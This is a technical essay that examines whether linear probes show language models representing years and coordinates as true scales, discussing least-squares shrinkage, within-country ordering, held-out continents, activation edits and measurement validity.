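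The result for centuries is weaker evidence for a timeline than it looks, because proximity error hardly tests order within a century. The dataset has up to 350 people per decade, so a recent century contains about 9% of the dataset. If a probe put everyone in the right century but in random order within it, its proximity error would be about two thirds of that, or 0.06. The real probes' error is about twice 0.06. A probe could also place a century left out of its training data fairly well even if the model had no timeline, because people write about the eighteenth century in words they use for the seventeenth and nineteenth too.

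Gurnee and Tegmark also compared the predicted and true centres of missing countries and states. The angle was about right, so the probe put each country on the correct side of the map, but the absolute position was wrong. They concluded that the probes find real spatial features but memorise how to convert them into degrees.

One difficulty with this explanation is that three points not on one line are enough to fix a linear conversion between two flat maps, and each of these probes had well over a hundred other countries to learn from. If the activations contained a single flat map, the probe would have nothing left to memorise about the missing country. Perhaps a probe with thousands of weights relies on country features when it can, because they are so reliable in training, and gives too little weight to the coordinates. Another possibility is that there is no flat map. Gurnee and Tegmark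 concede that the model might have a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that cross national borders. Features for "Spanish-speaking" and "Andean", for instance, would put a missing Bolivia in South America but not in exactly the right place.

### Why a least-squares probe draws items together

Even if the model stored perfect coordinates, an imprecise probe would get distances wrong, because least squares pulls uncertain predictions towards the mean. We can calculate the strength of this pull if the probe is calibrated, meaning that the people it dates to 1800 died in 1800 on average, and likewise for every other output. Regressing the true values on a calibrated probe's predictions gives a slope of 1. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) attributes this measure, the calibration slope, to a 1983 paper by Copas.

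Let $e = y - \hat y$ be the error. In a calibrated probe, the error is uncorrelated with the prediction, as *On Correlation and Prediction Interval Reduction* (2024) states for the best linear predictor. The variances therefore add up, and R² is the share that belongs to the predictions, a decomposition also found in *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* (2010):

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat y) + \mathrm{Var}(e), \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

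Now regress the predictions on the true values instead. The slope is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y, y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y, \hat y + e)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = R^2$$

The probe therefore multiplies distances by R² on average. Llama-2-7B's R² for year of death is 0.78, so if two people died 100 years apart, the probe's predicted dates are 78 years apart. For latitude, R² is 0.88, so the predicted latitudes of places 10 degrees apart differ by 8.8 degrees.

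Pull towards the mean is well known among researchers who predict age from brain scans. In *Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features*, the predictions for people aged 7 to 20 had an R² of 0.76 and a slope of 0.77 on true age. The model overestimated the ages of the youngest participants and underestimated those of the oldest. *A Nonlinear Simulation Framework Supports Adjusting for Age When Analyzing BrainAGE* shows that least squares produces this pull whenever the correlation is imperfect.

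Probing studies rarely report this slope, but one of Barenholtz's results allows a check. Replacing each predicted year of death with the mean prediction for the person's true century raised R² from 0.78 to 0.94. This averaging removes the scatter within centuries but leaves the shrinkage. With a slope of 0.78, the shrinkage should leave an error of about 0.22², or 5% of the variance, which would give an R² of 0.95, close to the observed 0.94.

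*White matter brain age as a biomarker of cerebrovascular burden* corrects the shrinkage in its age predictions by subtracting the intercept from each prediction and dividing by the slope. This restores distances on average but also magnifies the errors. For a calibrated probe, R² drops to $2 - 1/R^2$, so 0.78 becomes 0.72 and 0.50 becomes zero. A straight-line correction also cannot change the correlation between predictions and true values. In the study of people aged 7 to 20, the correlation rose from 0.87 to 0.92 after correction, so the procedure must have used information besides the predictions, probably each person's true age. A probe corrected that way would no longer predict from the activation alone.

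Shrinkage is easy to confuse with compression in the model. Shrinkage multiplies all gaps by roughly the same factor, so equal gaps stay equal. Under compression, such as a logarithmic scale of years before the present, the sixteenth century would take up much less room than the twentieth. To tell them apart, a researcher could average the probe's outputs for each true century and compare the gaps between neighbouring averages. Gaps of about 78 years throughout would point to shrinkage, and gaps that narrow with age would suggest compression.

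Narrowing gaps could also mean that the activations contain less information about older figures, since a probe predicts values closer to the mean when it has less information. The same problem affects maps. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* found larger errors for southern places, so a probe may well shrink distances more in Australia than in France. Measuring distances between activations without fitting a probe, as Cacioli did for numbers, avoids this ambiguity.

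### Rank correlation with few components

Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted probes to a small number of principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, which cut the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000. As they added components, the Spearman correlation rose much faster than R². They took this as further evidence that the model represents space and time explicitly. They argue that the features are prominent enough to appear in the top dozen components, and that the probe needs the extra weights only to convert the model's coordinates into degrees or years. They add that the first few components mainly separate kinds of items.

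But some of the gap between Spearman correlation and R² comes from how R² is calculated. For a calibrated probe, R² is the square of the ordinary correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 gives an R² of only 0.25. Because Spearman correlation is often close to ordinary correlation, it would rise ahead of R² even if the model represented latitude perfectly linearly and the first components captured it with some noise. A better test would compare Spearman correlation with the square root of R².

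Rank correlation also becomes high once the groups are in the right order, as the century probe in the example of the four deaths showed. It gives little weight to the few ancient figures who died long before everyone else, whereas R² gives them a lot because their squared distances from the mean are so large. A probe that dates Cleopatra to AD 600 makes a very large squared error but may move her past relatively few people in the ranking.

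Barenholtz's results suggest that fine detail depends more on the smaller components than broad position does. Keeping only 300 components lowered Llama-2-7B's R² by no more than 0.02. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true position fell more, from 0.35 to 0.29 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.18 for longitude.

### Order within countries and centuries

To measure how much group membership could explain, Barenholtz computed the share of variance that lies between groups:

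$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the group means, weighted by group size}}{\text{total variance}}$$

Grouping by country gives an $\eta^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, and grouping by century gives 0.996. Even a predictor that uses only whether someone died before 500, between 500 and 1400, or later reaches an R² of 0.80, slightly higher than the Llama-2-7B probe.

Barenholtz therefore subtracted each group's mean from both the predictions and the true values in the test set, then correlated the remainders. A predictor that returns the average for an item's true country or century scores zero on this measure.

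| Input | Latitude / longitude, within continents | Latitude / longitude, within countries | Year of death, within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.33 / 0.14 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.64 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.12 |
| True country's average | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0 | – |

Within continents, knowing only a place's country is enough to do better than the probes on Llama-2-7B, even though their results look good. Within countries and centuries, the probes order places and dates poorly. If the values were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.35 would mean the probe puts two towns in the same country in the right north–south order about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A correlation of 0.12 would mean it orders two deaths in the same century correctly 54% of the time. Large countries also dominate the figures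 for places, because their towns are furthest from the national average.

Barenholtz infers that the language models' advantage lies mostly in choosing the right country or century. For centuries, the low correlations don't support that inference, because a blurred timeline without any groups would produce them too. Suppose the probe's output were simply the true year, shrunk by R², plus a random error of the same typical size for everyone. The expected correlation within groups would then be

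$$r_{\text{within}} = \sqrt{\frac{R^2(1-\eta^2)}{1 - R^2\eta^2}}$$

For Llama-2-7B and year of death, the expected value is $\sqrt{0.78 \times 0.004 / (1 - 0.78 \times 0.996)}$, or 0.12. Here are the expected and observed values.

| Input | Year of death, expected / observed | Latitude, expected / observed | Longitude, expected / observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.19 / 0.06 | 0.18 / 0.05 |
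| Pythia-2.8B | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.20 | 0.32 / 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.42 / 0.23 |

For year of death, the match is close for all three inputs. The probes order people badly within a century because their estimates are off by about a century. The poor ordering therefore doesn't show whether the model has a feature for each century. It also doesn't favour the coordinate view, since averaged word vectors fit the same pattern.

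For places, by contrast, every observed value is well below what a blurred map would give, so the probes do separate countries better than they separate towns within them. Replacing each of Llama-2-7B's predictions with the mean prediction for the place's true country raises R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, so on balance this probe's distinctions between towns in the same country make its predictions less accurate.

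Models' answers show a similar pattern. *GPSBench* (2026) asked models to identify places from their coordinates, and 92.7% of the answers named the wrong city. Of those, 80.4% still named the right country. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 96.8% of countries right, got only 23.0% of cities right. These figures alone can't show that models sort places by country, because a model that knew only approximate locations would also get the country right far more often than the city.

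### What remains after removing the country

Fitting an ordinary probe puts little weight on order within countries, because getting that order right would improve R² by 0.04 at most. Barenholtz therefore removed group membership from the activations before fitting a new probe. He used linear regression to predict each activation from the item's true country or century, and subtracted the prediction. This removed a fifth to a quarter of the variation in the activations for places, and less than 4% for historical figures.

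R² fell to 0.01 or less for every target. A drop this large is expected, because once the activations carry no linear information about country, the new probe can predict only differences within countries, which make up 3 to 4% of the variance.

Within countries, the correlation for Llama-2-7B rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude, while Pythia-2.8B reached 0.47 and 0.49. The original probe had chosen its weights to separate countries, which evidently added noise within them. Barenholtz writes that within groups "every representation orders items poorly", which is true of the original probes but understates how well the activations preserve order. The new probe used the same weights for every country, which fits the coordinate view that north is the same direction in activation space for France as for Brazil.

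About a quarter of the place names include a state or province, so some of the new probe's order within countries could also come from distinguishing states such as Iowa and Texas. Subtracting state averages would test this, but Barenholtz subtracted only country averages.

Word associations also explain some of the order. He removed whatever static vectors could still predict in the activations, beyond country membership. Llama-2-7B's correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 when he removed the same amount of variation in random directions. Associations can order places even without country information. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* cites a 2012 study by Louwerse and Benesh, who predicted the coordinates of places in Middle-earth from word co-occurrences in *The Lord of the Rings*.

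For year of death, removing the century left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.13. Also removing the static vectors' contribution lowered it to 0.03. Llama-2-7B's activations have only a little order within centuries, and nearly all of it is therefore available from the words people use about each person.

### Leaving out a continent or a longer period

When a single country is left out, the probe is still trained on its neighbours. Barenholtz set a harder test by leaving out each of five continents in turn, and did the same with five periods containing about equal numbers of deaths. The table gives the median errors for Llama-2-7B.

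| Missing continent | Latitude / longitude error | Missing period | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 19.5° / 16.9° | 935 BC to 1150 | 509 years |
| Americas | 26.6° / 152.5° | 1151 to 1385 | 133 years |
| Asia | 6.5° / 70.3° | 1386 to 1599 | 108 years |
| Europe | 34.4° / 23.6° | 1600 to 1814 | 97 years |
| Oceania | 54.4° / 147.8° | 1815 to 2021 | 337 years |
| *None (random split)* | *3° / 8°* | *None (random split)* | *101 years* |

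The longitude error for the Americas is so large that the probe must have put the typical place there somewhere between eastern Europe and the Pacific. Over all the held-out continents, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. Barenholtz points out that these predictions are worse than simply predicting the mean of the held-out coordinates for every place.

But the probe doesn't have access to that mean. Always guessing the average of the other four continents would also give a negative R², because leaving out a continent moves the average away from it. With rough values for the continents' centres, this guess would score about −0.3 for latitude and −0.7 for longitude. Llama-2-7B therefore does only slightly better than a guess made with no information about the place. GloVe does worse than that guess, scoring −0.52 for latitude and −0.89 for longitude.

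For year of death, a constant guess would score about −0.5. GloVe scores −0.11, Pythia-2.8B 0.11 and Llama-2-7B 0.19, so all three contain some information that carries over to an unseen period. The probes do much better on gaps in the middle of the timeline than at the ends. When the years 1600 to 1814 are left out of training, Llama-2-7B's error on them is 97 years, about the same as its usual error, while always guessing the mean of the other periods would typically miss by roughly 350. But when the probe is trained on deaths up to 1814, its error on later deaths is 337 years. Ordinary shrinkage explains only part of that error. The mean of the earlier deaths is around 1300, so a slope of 0.78 would put a death in 1918 about 140 years too early.

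If the probe had found a straight time direction in the model, it should have extrapolated as well as it interpolated. The results seem more consistent with the probe dating a missing period from the periods around it. Larger models might extrapolate better.

These results seem much worse than Gurnee and Tegmark's, partly because the held-out blocks are so different. Holding out a country or century usually leaves neighbours on all sides, while holding out a continent removes a large part of the range of coordinates.

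The same mistake can also affect proximity error and R² differently. Suppose a probe trained without New Zealand places it in eastern Australia, 2,000 km too far west. Few other predictions fall near New Zealand, so hardly any are closer to Auckland than Auckland's own prediction, and its proximity error stays low. R², however, counts the square of the full distance. A probe can therefore do fairly well on proximity error, which measures whether a place is in roughly the right neighbourhood relative to other places, but fail on R², which measures whether distances hold in degrees. Neither measure shows order within the held-out group, which would need a separate correlation for each block.

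### Descriptions of places between known places

A model that represents geography continuously should be able to describe a location between places it has learned about. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this within two cities, Los Angeles and London, in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*. They collected over 220,000 short location descriptions from Airbnb listings in each city and divided the cities into grid cells, roughly 500 metres wide in Los Angeles and a little over a kilometre wide in London. They then trained three open models to describe a location, leaving out 20% of the cells.

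The models received the location as a cell number, as coordinates written in text, or as a continuous encoding. A cell number identifies the group but doesn't show which cells are neighbours. Text coordinates contain the position, but as a string of digits. A continuous encoding gives nearby locations similar input vectors. As a baseline, Chu and colleagues copied the descriptions of the four nearest training locations. The table shows how similar in meaning the generated descriptions were to the real ones in the missing cells, as a range over the three models.

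| Form of the location | Los Angeles | London |
|---|---|---|
| Cell number | 0.489–0.493 | 0.508–0.524 |
| Copied from nearest locations | 0.521 | 0.531 |
| Coordinates as text | 0.533–0.542 | 0.552–0.560 |
| Continuous encoding | 0.543–0.552 | 0.561–0.562 |

The models that had only cell numbers did worst, as expected from the country-centre argument, because a number that never occurred in training gives no information about the new cell's surroundings. The models with coordinates or the continuous encoding did better than copying, so they had learned something that applies between known locations. However, the differences are small.

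These results concern models with extra training on each city. Before that training, the same models described even the training locations about as badly as a random choice of descriptions, or only slightly better. Chu and colleagues also grouped the models' activations for a grid of locations into ten clusters and mapped them. Without the extra training, the clusters formed at most weak horizontal and vertical bands, which the researchers attributed to the digits of the coordinates. With the continuous encoding, the clusters formed connected regions. But that encoding makes neighbouring locations similar before the model processes them, so the connected regions may reflect the input as much as what the model learned.

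Chu and colleagues also fitted nonlinear probes that predict coordinates from descriptions, and split the data at random instead of by cell. The results can therefore show that the activations contain information about location, but not that a probe would place an unseen neighbourhood correctly.

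## Whether changing the probed quantity changes the model's answer by the right amount

A probe can find a birth year in an activation even if the model never uses it. Suppose the activations for people's names vary with birth year along two directions. Later layers use the first to answer questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?". The second only reflects how old-fashioned the name is, and later layers don't use it. A regression can predict birth year from either direction or a mixture of the two, and its R² won't show which it used.

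Researchers can find out by changing the activation and checking whether the answer changes. The same experiment can test magnitude. For a probe with weights $w$, the smallest edit that raises its output by $\delta$ years is

$$\Delta h = \frac{\delta}{\|w\|^2}\,w, \qquad \text{since } w^\top \Delta h = \delta$$

Popper was born in 1902. The table shows three ways in which a model might respond to such edits.

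| Years added to the probe's output | Direction unused | Order only | Order and intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1902 | 1899 | 1882 |
| +20 | 1902 | 1930 | 1922 |
| +40 | 1902 | 1933 | 1942 |

Shrinkage makes the last column harder to interpret. If a probe shrinks gaps to 78% of their true size on average, adding 78 to its output might be enough to move the model's answer by 100. Copying the value from a real person avoids choosing a scale.

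### Edits to city locations in 2023

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first such experiments on geography, to answer the objection that Gurnee and Tegmark had found only a correlation. They fitted probes for latitude and longitude to DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, both with fewer than 2 billion parameters. They then changed each city's activation in small steps that moved the probe's output towards or away from the city's true position.

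In the first test, a separate classifier named the city's country from the model's last layer. Moving the city's activation towards its true position raised the classifier's accuracy, moving it away lowered the accuracy, and random changes made no difference. Moving Tokyo's activation towards Buenos Aires raised the scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan, China and South Korea, but not enough to change the answer. This is weak evidence that the model uses the coordinates, because the edit could travel along the residual stream to the last layer and change the classifier's output without any part of the model having used it.

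The second test checked which word GPT-Neo predicted after a prompt ending "is located in the country of". Moving the activation eighty steps towards the true position raised accuracy by only 0.0018, while moving it eighty steps away cut accuracy to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best, so extra spatial information couldn't help much. But the two edits probably also differed greatly in size. With a linear probe and squared error, the steps shrink as the probe's prediction nears the target and grow as it moves away. Eighty steps away could therefore push the activation far outside its usual range and damage the answer for reasons unrelated to geography.

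Chen and colleagues' results show at most that these edits can affect answers about countries, though they conclude that language models learn and use an internal model of space. They did not check whether moving a city twice as far doubles the effect.

### Edits along partial least squares directions

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) edited six attributes: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each attribute, they asked four open models about 1,000 well-known people or places. They fitted regressions to the models' answers instead of the true values.

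They used partial least squares, which builds a regression from a few directions. Let $X$ hold the activations and $y$ the answers, both with their means subtracted. The first direction is the one along which the activations have the largest covariance with the answers:

$$u_1 = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \mathrm{Cov}(Xu,\,y) = \frac{X^\top y}{\|X^\top y\|}$$

The method then removes the part of $X$ that the first direction accounts for, finds the next direction in what is left, and, after the last direction, regresses $y$ on the activations' positions along all of them. Covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so the method favours directions along which the activations vary a lot and correlate with the answers. For each attribute, two to six directions were enough to reach 95% of the best R².

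Heinzerling and Inui then added multiples of a single direction to the activations for 100 people or places they had not used in the fit. They took 80 steps across the range of values seen in training, and made each edit at five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens. Here are their scores for Llama-2-13B on four of the attributes.

| Attribute | R² of the regression | Spearman correlation, edit and answer |
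|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Population | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.88 |

Elevation is the hardest of the four quantities to predict but the easiest to edit, so how well a probe fits does not reliably indicate whether an edit will work.

These correlations test only whether answers move in the right direction, not whether they change in proportion to the edit. Heinzerling and Inui also did not express their edits in years or metres. Their examples suggest that the changes are far from proportional. This is how the model's answer for Popper changed along one of the birth-year directions:

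| Edit, as a share of the largest | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated birth year | 1880 | 1882 | 1882 | 1902 | 1929 | 1964 | 2012 | 2012 |

The Spearman correlation here is 0.98. Yet the largest upward edit adds 110 years, while the largest downward edit subtracts only 22, nearly all of it in the first small step. The population of the German town of Zittau jumps from 40,000 to 10 million at the first upward step and eventually reaches 7.5 billion, also with a correlation of 0.98. Heinzerling and Inui say the activation space is apparently monotonic but not linear in this direction. They suspect the jumps come partly from tokenization and from figures that appear often in text, such as the population of the Earth. The quantity inside the model could therefore change more smoothly than the answers do.

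Editing the birth year also changed the stated death year, with a correlation of 0.68. This is partly reasonable, since someone born in 1968 can't have died in 1950. But in Llama-2-7B, the average correlation was 0.53 for unrelated attributes, not far below the 0.65 for the attribute being edited. In the 13B model, the averages were 0.58 for unrelated attributes and 0.85 for the edited one. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use one general direction from small to large for many attributes. They leave open whether an edit that adds 100 years to a birth year would add 100 metres to an elevation or change it by a similar share of its usual range.

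In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024), the same kind of edit often changed Llama-3-8B's yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether one person was born before another. For latitude, it had little more effect than an edit along a random direction, but the model was also close to guessing on those questions. The score counted any changed answer, including changes opposite to what the edit should have caused. Such questions could measure magnitude if the size of the edit were varied systematically, which El-Shangiti and colleagues did not do. For example, Lionel Messi was born two years after Cristiano Ronaldo, so an edit that makes Messi older should change the answer once it exceeds two years.

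Modell came closer to testing whether the answer changes by the right amount. For 1,400 songs, films and books, he added the point for a target year on his fitted time curve to Llama-2-7B's activation, then measured the probability that the model would give a year within two years of the target. The edits had some success, depending on the layer and the target year, but no longer worked by layer 20. Steering to the 1950s often stopped the model from giving a valid year.

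### Swapping one person's birth year for another's

In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), a NeurIPS workshop paper, Emneby, Yocum and Allen compared three ways of finding a birth-year direction. They gave Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19", about people born between 1900 and 1999, and saved the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name. The next token gives the decade, so they numbered the decades from 0 for the 1900s to 9 for the 1990s and summarised the model's answer as their average, weighted by the model's probabilities.

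To test a direction $v$ of length 1, they took a base person, perhaps born in the 1920s, and a source person, perhaps born in the 1980s. They then gave the base activation the source's value along $v$:

$$\Delta a = (v^\top a_{\text{source}} - v^\top a_{\text{base}})\,v$$

If the model reads the birth year from $v$ alone, its answer should move to the 1980s. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the answer after the swap and the source's decade.

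The researchers found the first direction with ordinary least squares, which doesn't penalize large weights, and the second with ridge regression, which does. They tried a range of ridge penalties and chose the one with the lowest intervention loss. They found the third direction with distributed alignment search, which starts from a random direction and adjusts it to make the model's answers after swaps as accurate as possible.

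| Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along it | Angle to the trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Trained on swaps | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The probe loss is the mean squared error in predicting birth year, with birth years scaled to a variance of 1, so R² is 1 minus the probe loss. The least-squares probe has an R² of 0.93, but swapping along its direction gives a loss of 13.7, the same as leaving the activation unchanged. Swapping works best along the trained direction, which has an R² of only 0.31. The ridge direction is fairly close to the trained one, although each ridge probe was fitted only to predict birth years.

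Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored these directions on the same prompts. With 4,096 weights and 8,000 prompts, least squares would reach an R² of about 0.5 even on random targets, so its R² of 0.93 overstates how well it predicts. In a separate check, when they fitted the probes on 80% of the prompts, the least-squares loss rose from 0.05 on those prompts to 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Ordinary held-out testing would therefore have favoured ridge. Gurnee and Tegmark chose their penalty by held-out testing, so the failure of least squares is no reason to distrust their probes.

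### Why least squares favours directions that hardly vary

The principal components of the activations are uncorrelated, so a regression on them splits into one small problem per component. Let $z_j$ be the value of item $j$ along one component and $f_j$ the target, both with mean zero. The weight $w$ minimises

$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w\big(\sum_j z_j^2 + \lambda\big) = \sum_j z_j f_j$. Dividing by the number of items $n$ turns the sums into a variance and a covariance:

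$$w = \frac{\text{covariance}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

A component unrelated to birth year will still have a small covariance with it by chance, typically $\sigma_z\sigma_f/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma_z$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Without a penalty, the component's weight is this covariance divided by $\sigma_z^2$, or about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_z\sqrt n)$, which grows without limit as $\sigma_z$ shrinks. With a penalty, the divisor can't fall below $\lambda/n$, so the weight goes to zero instead.

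Emneby and colleagues' best penalty was 10,000, which makes $\lambda/n$ equal to 1.25. Two imaginary components show the effect.

| Component | Covariance | Variance | Least-squares weight | Ridge weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, hardly varies | 0.00011 | 0.0001 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |
| Related, correlation 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Least squares gives the unrelated component more than four times the weight of the related one, while ridge gives it about two thousand times less. A swap along the least-squares direction also changes the activation very little, because people's activations hardly differ along that direction. Based on the measured variances, a typical swap along the ridge direction is more than 13 times as large.

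Stronger penalties don't always help. As the penalty $\lambda$ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances, so the probe's direction approaches the first partial least squares direction. In Llama-2-7B, the intervention loss fell and then rose as the penalty increased, so the best direction lay between the least squares and partial least squares directions.

### A small model with known correct answers

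No formula gives the exact probabilities that Llama-2 should assign to each decade after an edit. Emneby and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on a small transformer that an earlier study had trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states, three in this case, and produces a visible symbol at each step. The best predictor computes the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. These three probabilities form a belief, which determines the exact probabilities for the next symbol.

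The researchers fitted probes for the belief, used the probes to shift the belief by known amounts, and compared the transformer's predictions with the exact ones. This is a full test of magnitude, because they knew how much every prediction should change.

| Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Trained on swaps | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

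The ridge probe decodes about 40 times worse than least squares but controls the model's predictions about 110 times better. Held-out testing would not have revealed the problem. On sequences left out of the fit, least squares still decoded about ten times better than ridge, and its edits still had almost no effect. This is the paper's best evidence that a probe can decode a quantity accurately without capturing what the model uses to make its predictions.

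The failure is extreme partly because a single component with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ holds 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Such a tiny variance is probably rounding error, and many regression programs would discard the component. The main experiment used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so chance covariance from sampling can't explain the result. Emneby and colleagues do not establish the source of the covariance.

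### What a partial shift means

In Llama-2-7B, the best swaps only halved the intervention loss. Without a swap, the loss is 13.7, and its square root is 3.7 decades, so the answer is typically 37 years from the source's decade. After a swap, the error is still about 27 years for the ridge direction and 25 for the trained one. If every swap moved the answer by the same fraction $s$ of the way from base to source, the loss would be $(1-s)^2 \times 13.7$, so $s$ would be about 0.28 for the ridge direction and 0.32 for the trained one.

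A swap that moves the answer only part of the way can still preserve the relative sizes of intervals. The shift may be partial because the model spreads the birth year over several directions, as Heinzerling and Inui's regressions suggest, while the swap changes only one. Later layers could also recover the original year from other tokens of the name. If every swap moved the answer 30% of the way, a 60-year gap would still have six times the effect of a 10-year gap. To test this, researchers would need to compare that percentage for small and large gaps, because an average loss combines them.

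Another possible explanation for the average loss, and a less favourable one, is that a swap simply erases the birth year, so that the model always answers with the average decade. If the base and source people are paired at random, the loss without a swap is roughly twice the variance of the decades, and always answering with the average would roughly halve it, to about 6.9. The loss is 7.1 with the ridge direction and 6.4 with the trained one.

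Emneby and colleagues also plot the actual change in the answer against the expected change, but the plot would slope upward even if the swap only erased the birth decade. Answers for people born early would rise to the average and answers for people born late would fall to it, giving a slope of about one half. Erasure seems unlikely, because the swaps are moderate in size and copy real values. Predicting the edited answer from the source's and base's decades separately would settle the question, since the source's decade would have no effect after erasure.

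### Whether edited activations are still natural

An edit can produce the expected answer by pushing the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Swaps reduce this risk because the copied value belongs to a real person, but its combination with the rest of the state may still be unnatural. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the edge, but taking the first coordinate from the first point and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is about 1.4 from the centre and so outside the disc. Similarly, a swap could combine a birth year in the 1980s with everything else the model encodes about a star of silent films.

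Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention, including distributed alignment search, moved activations away from their natural distribution. These shifts are harmless if they don't affect later layers, but misleading if they activate a part of the network that is normally inactive and happens to give the expected answer.

Some of the edits to dates are much larger than a swap. Heinzerling and Inui kept each edit within the observed range along its direction, but repeated it at five successive layers. If the edits add up in the residual stream, the total could be well outside that range. Modell multiplied the points on his curve by 100. He defines the curve on the same scale as the activations, so these edits would be about a hundred times as large as the natural differences between years.

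The trained direction is also an imperfect reference. Liu and Chen (2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*) planted silent pathways in language models and found that directions trained on intervention outcomes tended to use them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, they found almost no successful edits that relied on unusual activity in later layers.

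## Using known quantities to test how faithfully probes measure

Researchers also fit probes to attributes that have no agreed scale, such as how truthful a model is being or what emotion a character in a story feels. If a probe for fear gives one story 0.8 and another 0.4, nobody can check whether the first character is twice as afraid. Years of death, coordinates and numbers have known values, so researchers can test a probing method on them first, checking order, intervals, calibration and performance outside the training range. These tests can expose faults that researchers could not detect when probing for an attribute like fear.

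### What a faithful measurement requires

Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to validate the test as a predictor of sweating, but not as a measure of proneness to anxiety, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. If it measures anxiety, its scores should also correlate with other signs of anxiety, such as friends' ratings of tenseness, and not with social class or career plans. Cronbach and Meehl call the laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observations its nomological network.

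A high R² shows that a probe predicts latitude well, but not that the model represents latitude.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish a construct from its operationalisation, the procedure used to measure it. Their simplest example is height. Each measurement is the true height plus an error, $\hat h_n = h + \epsilon_n$, and if the errors average zero, the mean of many measurements approaches the true height. That assumption can fail, as on dating websites, where men overstate their height more often than women do, and by more. Socioeconomic status is harder to measure because researchers can't observe it and have to infer it from income, education or occupation.

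Researchers can observe a person's year of death directly, as they can height. They can only infer the year a model has stored for that person, using the model's answers, probes and interventions, so the stored year is more like socioeconomic status. True dates can therefore fully check a probe's predictions, but they give only indirect evidence about the year the model has stored.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, lists several kinds of validity from Jacobs and Wallach's framework. The last column gives one way each could apply to a probe for year of death.

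| Validity | Question | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the measure cover all relevant aspects? | test people from every period, region and profession |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures? | compare the outputs with the years the model gives when asked |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other construct? | compare people who died in the same year but had different professions or languages |
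| Predictive | Does it predict related observations? | predict which of two people the model will say died first |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what people already know? | check that most kings come before their successors |

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property. Harding includes the third criterion because representations should explain failures as well as successes. For example, a model might classify a correct sentence as ungrammatical because it misrepresents the noun "waltzes" as a verb. Harding defines the criteria for properties with a finite set of labels, such as parts of speech,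 so they do not cover order or distance. For a quantity, the second criterion must also require that changing the activation changes the model's answer by the right amount.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps close versions of the first two criteria but rejects the third. It argues that a system can still succeed reliably at some tasks using a mostly inaccurate representation, so misrepresentation alone does not explain failure.

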